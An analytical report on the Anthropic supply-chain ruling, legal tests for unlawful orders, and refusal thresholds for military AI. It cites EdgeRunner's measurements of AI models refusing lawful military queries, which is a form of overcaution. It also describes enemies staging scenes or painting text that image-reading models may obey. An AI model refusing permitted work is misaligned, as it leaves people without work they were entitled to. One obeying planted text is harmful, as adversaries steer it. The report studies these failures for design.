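Section 4713 comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the section covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude within the meaning of the statute because training Claude to decline certain tasks changes how it functions.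 Katsas accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions" but thought the motive irrelevant.

Katsas also cited training in answer to the objection that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The two courts' apparently conflicting findings can both be true, because Anthropic cannot change the copy of Claude that the department already runs but can train the next version to refuse more. The reported refusals are weaker evidence that it would do this to enforce the two limits, because they concerned other requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation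 Upheld* (2026) also notes that Anthropic later resolved them.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and had given the company prompt notice and a way to contest the decision.

Henderson thought the majority had applied the statute beyond its purpose. In her view, Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points although Congress's own words describe different threats.

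The majority has good reason to distinguish "any person" from "an adversary", because Congress chose different words in the two statutes. Its reading of "manipulate" is harder to defend. The word ends a list that begins with sabotage, yet on the majority's reading it covers the ordinary work of every AI developer, since all of them train their models to decline something. As further safeguards, the statute requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but judges are reluctant to second-guess such findings. When the same court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

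The ruling matters for any refusal a developer trains into a model, whatever standard the refusal comes from. Training a model to decline an order to deny quarter is also manipulation in the majority's sense. The department would hardly exclude a model for a refusal it wants, but a developer that trains in a stricter reading of proportionality than the department's could face exclusion even if the stricter reading is correct. Developers therefore have a strong reason to clear each trained refusal with the customer first, which makes developer policy less useful as an independent check on that customer.

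### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether using Claude for autonomous weapons or for the mass surveillance of Americans would be lawful, or whether Claude is reliable enough for either task. They also did not settle who decides what "lawful" means when the company and the department disagree, whether a military AI should refuse an unlawful order, or which standard it should apply. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on whether the government could make a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions.

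The two rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, including the government-wide ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive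 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. If he is right, the panel's reading of "manipulate" may not stand.

### The government's case

A commander has to know what his equipment will do. Suppose the drone team's system takes 20 steps to turn a request into a plan, and the model has a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing at each step. The chance of getting through all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so about one lawful plan in three would stall. The team would need a second system or have to do the work by hand under fire. A unit that relies on the model for missile defence may not have time for either.

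The government also feared refusals it could not foresee. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes the government's lawyer Eric Hamilton, who worried that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software". Nobody can rule this out by reading a model's parameters, and tests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the company might be reason enough for the label.

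Michael also alleged that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander could accept that during an attack. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied under oath that the company had ever wanted a role in approving operations. She said it had offered contract language that disclaimed any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy. Even so, a limit with exceptions needs a procedure for granting them, and a procedure that depends on reaching a company by phone would be a serious defect.

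The other half of the government's case is about authority. It rests on the same democratic argument that supports domestic law, that elected officials answer to voters while a company's managers answer to its owners. If the department buys from five developers, each with its own moral limits, one developer's system could allow a strike that another's blocks. Soldiers would fight under rules that no public body had adopted. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that supplies a critical system and keeps control over lawful military uses.

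Ending one contract may not solve the problem either, because other contractors build Claude into their own products. The department argued that its ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that this concern was missing from Michael's memo and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

The argument from predictability is strongest against vague refusals that come from training and weaker against two written limits, because a commander who knows that Claude may not release weapons on its own can use another system for that task. The argument from authority strongly supports the government's right to choose its suppliers and set its own terms, but gives much less support to punishing a company that refuses them. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic went far beyond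 choosing another supplier, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

### The developer's case

Developers learn things about a model that its buyers may not, because they train it, test it before release, and see how it fails for many customers. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about military expertise. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum take-off weight based on what it knows about the wing, and the air force still chooses its missions.

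An air force can ask for the test data behind the weight limit. Likewise, a developer that calls its model unreliable should provide error rates and the conditions under which it measured them. Otherwise the customer cannot tell a technical limit from a moral one. The department also tests each model on the kinds of tasks it has in mind, whereas Anthropic cannot see the classified work for which the department uses Claude.

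A developer can report its model's error rates and let the military decide whether to accept the risk. That works when the risk falls mainly on the military, for instance if the model misroutes its fuel trucks. It works less well for autonomous weapons, because the civilians whom the model mistakes for fighters haven't agreed to the risk. The government can answthat the state, not the company, has the legal duty to protect those civilians. But a developer that knows its model will probably confuse civilians with fighters still has its own reason not to supply it for autonomous weapons.

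A simpler argument for the developer is that it is free not to sell. The government and a company may each choose whom to do business with, so when they cannot agree, the normal result is no contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not decide what the military could do. This argument would weaken if only one company could do a vital job, because its refusal to sell would then amount to a decision about national defence. Laws such as the Defense Production Act exist partly for that situation.

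Developers can also point to the effect of exclusion on their competitors. In a brief to the district court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. "Any lawful use" clauses already give companies an incentive to train their models to refuse less often, including in some cases where a refusal would have stopped an unlawful strike. The threat of exclusion adds to that incentive.

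### What other developers' terms allow

The policy a company publishes for ordinary users often differs from the terms it gives a military. OpenAI's general usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, and require its approval for national security or intelligence work. Its contract with the department instead starts by allowing all lawful purposes and ties most of its limits to existing law, whereas Anthropic based its limits on AI's unreliability and on moral objections.

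Meta's policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, forbids military and warfare uses. Yet Meta had already opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. None of the three reasons quite explains an exception based on who the customer is, since a model does not become more reliable when an ally uses it. Meta also publishes the parameters of its Llama models, so people who ignore the policy can still run them. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an earlier Llama model.

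A developer can abandon a moral limit it set for itself, as Google did. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the company pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025 and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It did not need approval from any court, customer or legislature. A military AI whose refusals were based on Google's policy would have lost one of its clearest rules when the pledge ended.

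Microsoft has enforced its terms against a foreign military. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. It does not read its customers' content, so it needed journalists to alert it. Anthropic's limit on surveillance, by contrast, protected only Americans. A planning system sold to the Dutch army on the same terms could have tracked every non-American in Rotterdam without breaching the contract.

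## How clear the illegality must be before a machine refuses

Under any of the four standards, a machine will often be unsure whether a request breaks a rule. It may estimate the chance of a violation at 5 percent or at 60, and somebody has to decide in advance how high that chance must be before it refuses. Military law has long faced a similar question about soldiers. It usually blames them for obeying an unlawful order only if they knew it was unlawful or if its illegality was manifest. That rule is an obvious model for a machine, but courts use it to decide whom to punish.

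### The rule for soldiers

The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for US military trials, lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier disobeys it at his own risk. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in time of war, as reprinted in the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. The Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals quoted the same rule in *United States v. Hayes* (2025).

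A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* also requires subordinates to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. They don't have to screen orders for questionable points of law, and their duty to refuse is limited when they are not competent to judge whether an order breaks the relevant rule.

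| Order | A soldier who obeys | A soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Acts with justification | Commits an offence |
| Unlawful, but not manifestly | Has an excuse, unless he knew | Commits no offence if a judge finds the order unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Is criminally responsible | Does what the manual requires |

Refusing is riskier in the middle row than the table suggests. In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle points out that US courts have not let soldiers challenge the presumption that an order is lawful by disobeying it, unless the order was clearly unlawful. Soldiers also may not rely on every limit on the government's war powers, so an order can exceed the president's authority and still bind them. She wants soldiers to have a right to refuse any order that they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the legal powers of the person giving it.

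The best-known American case on the test is Lieutenant William Calley's. On 16 March 1968 his platoon entered the village of My Lai in South Vietnam, met no hostile fire and killed unarmed villagers. Calley said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, which the captain denied. The trial judge instructed the court-martial that a soldier must respond "not as a machine, but as a person", and that the test was whether a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful.

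Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that he could be convicted for obeying an order only if a person of "the commonest understanding" would see that it was illegal. Otherwise, they said, a soldier of less than ordinary understanding might face death for disobeying and an equally serious punishment for obeying. In *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), the U.S. Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction for murdering 22 people. It accepted that one cannot expect soldiers in combat to make fine legal judgements on disputed questions, but found no dispute that killing people who had submitted to their captors was illegal. Chief Judge Darden, dissenting, thought it too strict to judge soldiers in combat by what a person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal, partly because this punishes soldiers whose training inclines them not to challenge their superiors. Yet one soldier at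 My Lai refused Calley's order to shoot, and another refused to give him a machine gun.

Israel's leading case concerns the village of Kafr Qasim, where border police shot dead 49 Arab citizens in October 1956. The villagers were coming home from their fields and did not know that a curfew had begun, according to Al-Monitor (2016). *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) credits the trial with establishing the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality must fly over the order like a black flag. In a passage quoted in Ynet's *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*, he excluded illegality that is merely formal or obscure. TIME reported at the time that the court sentenced eight men to between seven and 17 years in prison, although none of them had initiated the order.

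The Rome Statute adopted a compromise on the defence of superior orders. Article 33, which ICRC's *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* reprints, relieves a person of responsibility for following an order only if he was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. It declares every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful. Fin-Jasper Langmack, in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, explains that some negotiators wanted no such defence at all, while others, chiefly the United States, wanted to protect soldiers who could not tell in the confusion of war whether an order was legal.

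Langmack notes that crimes against humanity include severe deprivations of liberty, whose illegality can depend on detailed facts and legal analysis. Holding villagers in a camp might be such a crime, although nothing about the order looks obviously illegal. Article 33 classifies orders to commit these crimes as manifestly unlawful, whether or not the soldier could see that they were illegal. A machine built on Article 33 would therefore need a list of crimes as well as a measure of how obvious the violation is.

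In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) finds that US military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminally enforceable duty to disobey one. Maurer, a retired army lawyer, wrote after reports of an order to kill the survivors of a boat strike. In his reading, whether an order is manifestly unlawful matters only when someone who obeyed it raises it as a defence.

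Maurer proposes that Congress define an unlawful order by five conditions. The broadest covers any order to commit a crime or violate another U.S. law or treaty, however hard the violation is to see. Others cover orders that exceed the authority of the person giving them, or that are not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to serve a valid military purpose. He would also require leaders who are substantially uncertain about an order's legality to take reasonable steps to confirm it, including asking a military lawyer when practicable. A designer could use this proposal more easily than the existing rule because it separates what makes an order unlawful from what to do when its legality is uncertain.

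### Why a machine could refuse sooner

An excuse relieves a person of blame for an act that remains unlawful. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, argues that a superior's order never justifies an international crime and can excuse one only to a limited extent, through a mistake of fact, a mistake of law or duress. He also treats instinctive obedience as the basis of a separate defence. These grounds concern what a person knew and how much pressure they were under. A machine has no guilt to excuse, and an unlawful strike does its victims the same harm even when its illegality is hard to see.

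A machine also can't be court-martialed, and it can look up a treaty in a second. On this argument, it should refuse or refer some orders that a soldier could obey without blame.

The soldier's rule also has a purpose unrelated to excuses, however. Units have to act together, so armies presume that orders are lawful, and that reason applies to machines as well. The threat of punishment also discourages soldiers from refusing without good cause. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, argues that an officer should disobey only orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical", report the refusal immediately and risk punishment. That risk gives the officer a strong reason to be sure before refusing. A machine risks no punishment, so only its design and testing can keep it from refusing too often.

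A machine may know less than the person giving the order. A former military lawyer writing in Deccan Herald imagines a ground commander asking a pilot over Iraq to bomb a farmhouse. The pilot cannot see inside, asks whether civilians are present, and is told that a military lawyer in the operations centre has cleared the strike. The writer thinks the pilot should drop the bomb, because individual soldiers lack the information to check every order, but that a platoon leader ordered by his commander to shoot a prisoner should refuse.

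A planning system will often be in the pilot's position. It may have the drone video but not the informant's report that explains why the building matters. Missing information like this is a good reason not to refuse outright, but it doesn't justify complying in silence. The pilot's question was a referral, and it took only one radio exchange. If the order is to shoot a prisoner, however, more context would rarely change the answer.

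Referral has a drawback if soldiers come to leave the judgement to lawyers. *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* (Bassok, 2023) describes this shift as part of the "juridification of war" and notes that whether juridification helps human rights is still disputed. At Kafr Qasim, two of the three units that received the order ignored it, according to The Conversation. Soldiers used to waiting for a legal adviser's answer might have been less ready to decide for themselves. A machine that refers doubtful requests should therefore still refuse the most clearly illegal ones without waiting for an answer.

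The machine also has to reconcile the presumption that orders are lawful with the presumption of civilian status that the *Law of War Manual* added in 2023. If an operator asks for a strike on "the fighters in the house" without attaching evidence, the first presumption favours planning the strike and the second favours holding back. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that adding the civilian presumption was a mistake and could endanger troops as well as civilians.

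A machine could sensibly apply the civilian presumption to evidence about the target, and the presumption of lawfulness to matters it cannot check, such as whether a higher headquarters has approved the operation. Neither the word "fighters" in a request nor the rank of the person making it should by itself overcome the civilian presumption. Maurer suspects from experience that soldiers question an order less when it comes from a senior officer, concerns a routine task or comes from someone they trust, and he would bar them from inferring lawfulness from any one of these alone. Designers could apply the same rule to a machine, and have it use rank only to check whether someone had authority to give the order.

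One error can also repeat across a fleet. Suppose three units each have a two-thirds chance of refusing an unlawful order. If they decide independently, all three will carry it out in one case in 27. If the same model makes a single decision for all three, with the same two-thirds chance of refusing, all three will carry it out in one case in three. On average two units refuse either way, but sharing the model makes the worst outcome nine times as likely.

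A fleet can also repeat a false refusal. If one air-defence battery wrongly refuses to fire, nearby batteries may cover the gap, but if every battery refuses at once, a city may be left undefended. Shared errors are therefore a reason to test the whole fleet, keep a second system ready and account for the harm from simultaneous failures. They are not a reason to raise the threshold, because a higher threshold would produce more missed refusals, which the fleet would also repeat.

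### Thresholds from costs

A designer can derive a threshold by comparing how bad the possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the order is unlawful (Kwik and colleagues use p for a proportionality threshold instead). Suppose we assign a penalty of 100 to a missed refusal, 10 to a false refusal, 1 to a referral, and 0 to a correct decision made without referral. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose also that a referral always resolves the question correctly.

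The expected cost of each response is:

- **Comply:** 100p, because complying is a mistake only if the order is unlawful.
- **Refuse:** 10(1 − p), because refusing is a mistake only if the order is lawful.
- **Refer:** 1, whatever p is.

Complying has a lower expected loss than referring when 100p < 1, so the machine complies when p is below 0.01. Refusing has a lower expected loss than referring when 10(1 − p) < 1, so the machine refuses when p is above 0.9. Between those values, it refers the request. At p = 0.4, for example, the expected loss is 40 for complying, 6 for refusing and 1 for referring.

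Courts don't attach a number to "manifestly unlawful", but a 0.9 probability of illegality is a plausible figure. The machine's upper threshold then resembles the soldier's rule. They differ much more below it, where a soldier who doesn't know that an order is unlawful can obey without criminal liability, but the machine refers everything down to 0.01. A machine that copied the soldier's rule without referral would comply up to 0.9 and refuse above it. That would make sense only if refusing a lawful order were nine times as bad as obeying an unlawful one. Few people would accept that ratio for a strike on a town, although some might for missile defence.

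If the legal adviser is busy and the team is under fire, a referral might carry a loss of 5 instead of 1, which moves both thresholds. The machine now complies when the probability p that an order is unlawful is below 0.05 and refuses when it is above 0.5. It therefore refers fewer orders and complies with or refuses more of them on its own. If the loss from a referral exceeds about 9.1, referring is never the best choice, and a single threshold remains at p = 10/110, or about 0.09. A machine that loses contact with its adviser would then refuse an order with a 10 percent chance of being unlawful, which is far below any ordinary meaning of "manifest".

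A referral probably won't always resolve correctly. Suppose the adviser approves one unlawful order in ten by mistake but never rejects a lawful one. The expected loss from a referral becomes 1 + 10p, since each mistaken approval adds a loss of 100. The lower threshold rises only slightly, to 0.011, but the machine should now refuse when p is above 0.45 instead of 0.9. The less reliable the human check is, the stronger the case for the machine to refuse by itself. This matters if an authority that wants an unlawful strike also chooses the lawyer who receives the referrals.

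The two thresholds should differ between tasks, because summarising drone video does much less damage than releasing a weapon, even if both serve the same unlawful strike. The machine's probability estimates must also be accurate. If it gives each of 1,000 orders a 5 percent chance of being unlawful, about 50 of them should turn out to be unlawful.

Designers can test this for facts, such as whether a building was a clinic, but testing it for disputed law is harder because nobody can discover later whether nine civilian deaths were excessive. One workable substitute is the share of qualified military lawyers who would call the order unlawful. A share near one half would mean that the law is disputed, and the machine should refer the request even if it has every fact.

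### Enemies who stage a scene

An enemy who learns what makes the machine refuse can try to trigger a refusal. He might paint a red cross on the roof of a command post, park an ambulance outside or broadcast recordings of children. Models that read images can sometimes mistake text in them for instructions, so he might also paint a message to the machine. IHL already forbids misusing the red cross and using civilians as shields, but an enemy who breaks those rules may gain more against a machine than against a human crew. The machine will tend to respond the same way each time, so he can try several disguises and reuse whichever works. This argument is based on the enemy's incentives, not on recorded cases.

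Suppose a region has 95 hospitals marked with a red cross and five command posts that falsely display one. A marked building has a 95 percent chance of being a hospital, so the machine refuses to plan a strike on it under the illustrative thresholds above. (The example ignores the rare hospital that has lost its protection.) If the enemy paints crosses on 45 more command posts, only 95 of 145 marked buildings are hospitals, or 66 percent. The machine should now refer these requests to a human. This makes the real hospitals less safe, because a human who expects deception may approve a strike on one of them.

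The enemy also gains if referrals take up the advisers' time. If one adviser can resolve six referrals an hour, referrals about 60 painted roofs will take her ten hours, and urgent questions may have to wait. The force could give urgent referrals a separate queue and watch for sudden clusters of similar ones.

Designers can also give more weight to signs that are hard to fake. A week of patients arriving at all hours is better evidence of a hospital than a painted red cross. But the machine should not ignore the red cross, since that would remove protection from every hospital with no other visible sign of its status. When the only evidence is something the enemy could have staged overnight, referring the decision to a human is better than refusing or complying.

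Deception can also lead a machine to carry out a strike it should refuse. An enemy might plant false reports to draw a strike onto a school and then publish the pictures. A higher threshold for refusal would make it harder for an enemy to block strikes by painting protective symbols on roofs, but it would also make a machine more likely to act on false reports like these.

### When unlawful orders are rare

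Most orders are lawful, which strongly affects how likely a refused order is to be unlawful. Suppose, again for illustration, that a force gives a machine 10,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful, and that the machine refuses 90 percent of the unlawful orders and 2 percent of the lawful ones.

| | Refused | Not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful requests | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |
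| Total | about 218 | about 9,782 | 10,000 |

If a machine refuses 18 unlawful requests and about 200 of 9,980 lawful ones, only roughly one in 12 of its refusals is correct. An operator who sees that many mistakes may start to override every refusal, including one that would have stopped a massacre. For half of its refusals to be correct, a machine that still caught 18 unlawful requests could refuse only 18 of the lawful ones, or about 0.18 percent.

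With the penalties used above, this machine does slightly worse than one that never refuses. Its two missed refusals add 200 and its 200 false refusals add 2,000, for a total penalty of 2,200. A machine that always complied would miss all 20 unlawful requests, for a total of 2,000. If the first machine referred the 218 doubtful requests instead of refusing them, its total would fall to 418, with 218 from the referrals and 200 from the two misses. Referral therefore makes a poor detector useful, provided that somebody has time to answer about two referrals per 100 requests.

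The calculation depends on who is giving the orders. A disciplined force with honest commanders might make twenty unlawful requests in 10,000. But if a commander has decided to clear a town of its inhabitants, a large share of his requests will be unlawful and most of the refusals will be correct. The machine therefore shouldn't treat a low average as proof that a particular order is lawful. It should also start with a much higher probability of illegality for some kinds of request, because an order to shoot people in custody, for example, is almost never lawful.

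### What EdgeRunner AI measured

Measured refusal rates can be far above the 2 percent in the example. EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells AI to militaries, tested models on 221 queries for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. Veterans wrote the queries without AI assistance, and EdgeRunner asked them for realistic, common requests that a model might still consider unsafe. The results date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced the leading models.

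| Model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) | Blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
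| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the few remaining cases, the model said it lacked the information to answer. EdgeRunner counted blank responses separately because they probably came from filters outside the model.

To score the responses, a program searched each one for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model then classified any response containing one as a refusal, a deflection or an admission of ignorance. Three judge models agreed at least 98.6 percent of the time, but EdgeRunner had not yet checked them against human labels. An evasive response with none of the listed phrases would have counted as an answer, so deflection may be more common than reported.

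Even the most responsive model in the table failed to answer a third of the queries. These percentages don't show how often a model would refuse in ordinary military work, because EdgeRunner chose queries that models were highly likely to refuse. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly. But the differences between models are informative, since all of them received the same queries. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent without its reasoning mode and 83.3 percent with it. Li and colleagues found that reasoning improved compliance with IHL, so a buyer should check whether it also increases false refusals.

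The results also weaken one argument for lowering the threshold. Nohle supports a wider right to refuse partly by citing research that ordinary people tend to obey too readily, but many of these models refused lawful requests. A designer who lowered the threshold on the assumption that models also obey too readily could make them refuse even more lawful requests.

The set contains no unlawful orders, so it measures how often a model wrongly refuses but not how often it wrongly complies. A model that answered all 221 queries would get a perfect score even if it would also plan the killing of prisoners. A buyer would learn more from matched pairs, such as a request to plan the transfer of 30 prisoners and a request to plan their execution. The test should report the two error rates separately, because a single average could hide the fact that a model refuses both requests or neither.

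## Targeted killing under the four standards

An order to shoot prisoners is unlawful in almost all circumstances. A targeted killing, in which a state deliberately uses lethal force against a selected individual who is not in its custody, is harder to judge because it can be a lawful attack or a murder. Its legality depends on whether there is an armed conflict, whether that conflict extends to the place of the strike, and whether the person is a fighter, a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, or neither. Without a conflict, it depends on whether the person poses an imminent threat to life. If the strike takes place in another state, the attacker also needs a legal ground for using force there.

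The US strikes on alleged drug boats raise all of these questions. On 2 September 2025, US forces hit a boat in the Caribbean and killed nine people. Two survivors were clinging to the wreckage when a follow-up strike killed them (KIOS, *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors*, 2026). The campaign differs from the killing of a named militant leader because US forces have mostly chosen boats by their routes and behaviour, often without publicly identifying the people on board.

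### The boat strikes and the opinion behind them

*Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), by a federal judge in New York, gives the sequence of events. On 25 July 2025, President Trump authorised military force against "foreign criminal groups" that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August, Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring forces to identify any individual first. The first strike took place on 2 September, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued its opinion on 5 September. Officers may have had earlier advice, but a machine that required a finished OLC opinion would not have had one at the time of the first strike.

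The opinion is secret, so outsiders know its reasoning only from leaks and officials' remarks. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive* quotes the government as saying that the cartels are "non-state armed groups" whose "actions constitute an armed attack against the United States". On this theory, the United States is in an armed conflict with them. The Intercept (2025) reported that the opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for the cartels. According to Bertrand's *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (2026), the targets come from a secret list of at least two dozen groups.

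The government can argue that the cartels are organised, armed and active across borders, that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that decades of arrests have not stopped the trade. Critics reply that smuggling is a crime and that the people on the boats are civilians. Just Security finds no legal basis for targeting the people, the boats or the drugs under either human rights law or the law of armed conflict. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said in September 2026 that the strikes were unlawful and plausibly amounted to crimes against humanity, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026).

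*US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) counts at least 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the latest strike, on 30 November, killed six people. Relatives of two Trinidadian men sued the government in January. In November, Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first suit by survivors, over an alleged drone attack on their boat in March. Ecuador's navy had searched the boat hours before the alleged attack and found no contraband.

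Engelmayer's rulings concern whether the opinion can stay secret, not whether it is correct. He held on 30 September that the government had adopted it as its "working law", meaning that the department follows it. That finding defeated two of the government's privilege claims. He has yet to decide whether a separate privilege for advice to the president still protects the opinion, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

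### Is there an armed conflict, and does it reach this place?

Under the *Tadić* test, fighting with a non-state group counts as an armed conflict only if the group is organised and the violence is protracted. The Israeli Supreme Court applied similar ideas in December 2006, when it ruled on a challenge by human rights groups to the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. It held that Israel was in a continuous armed conflict with the militant organisations and applied the law of international conflicts because the fighting crossed the state's borders. Six months earlier, the US Supreme Court in *Hamdan* had applied common Article 3, which covers conflicts "not of an international character", to the fight against al-Qaeda. The two courts classified the fighting differently, but both cases involved groups that had carried out bombings for years.

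Cartels kill many people in Latin America, but they were not fighting the United States when the strikes began. The government's theory therefore relies heavily on treating drug deaths as the result of an armed attack. Under the UN Charter, an armed attack triggers a state's right to self-defence, and Just Security identifies the main difficulty as whether shipping drugs qualifies as one. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Even a valid claim of self-defence would not establish protracted fighting between the parties. The critics have the stronger argument, because on the government's reading any sufficiently deadly trade could count as a war.

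A machine could count attacks and casualties and look for signs that a group has commanders, but counting could not settle the classification because the two sides disagree about which deaths to include. The lawyer who supplies the answer might get it from the people who want the strike. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes the New York Times's finding that the OLC opinion's premise of an armed conflict "derives heavily from assertions that the White House itself has put forward".

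If a conflict exists, states and experts also disagree about where it extends. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2011 that the United States did not regard its authority to fight al-Qaeda as limited to "hot" battlefields such as Afghanistan. On this view, a member of the group remains a target even if he flies to a peaceful country. The ICRC has argued that the conflict does not follow him there, since otherwise any city could become a battlefield. A Machine can read a target's coordinates, but a person has to choose which of these theories it applies.

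### Fighter, civilian or neither

The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats members of an organised armed group as lawful targets at any time if their continuous function is combat. Everyone else on the non-state side is a civilian, who loses protection only during a specific act that meets three conditions:

- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
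- It causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its purpose is to support one party to the conflict against another.

Driving ammunition to fighters at the front meets these conditions, but driving it from a factory to a port normally does not, because too many steps separate the trip from any harm.

The Israeli court reached a similar result through different reasoning. It refused to create a third category of "unlawful combatants", so it treated militants as civilians who lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. It interpreted that period broadly, so that someone who joins an armed organisation and carries out a chain of attacks remains a target during the short rests between them. People who plan attacks or send others to carry them out also participate directly, but people who sell the group food or give it money do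 not.

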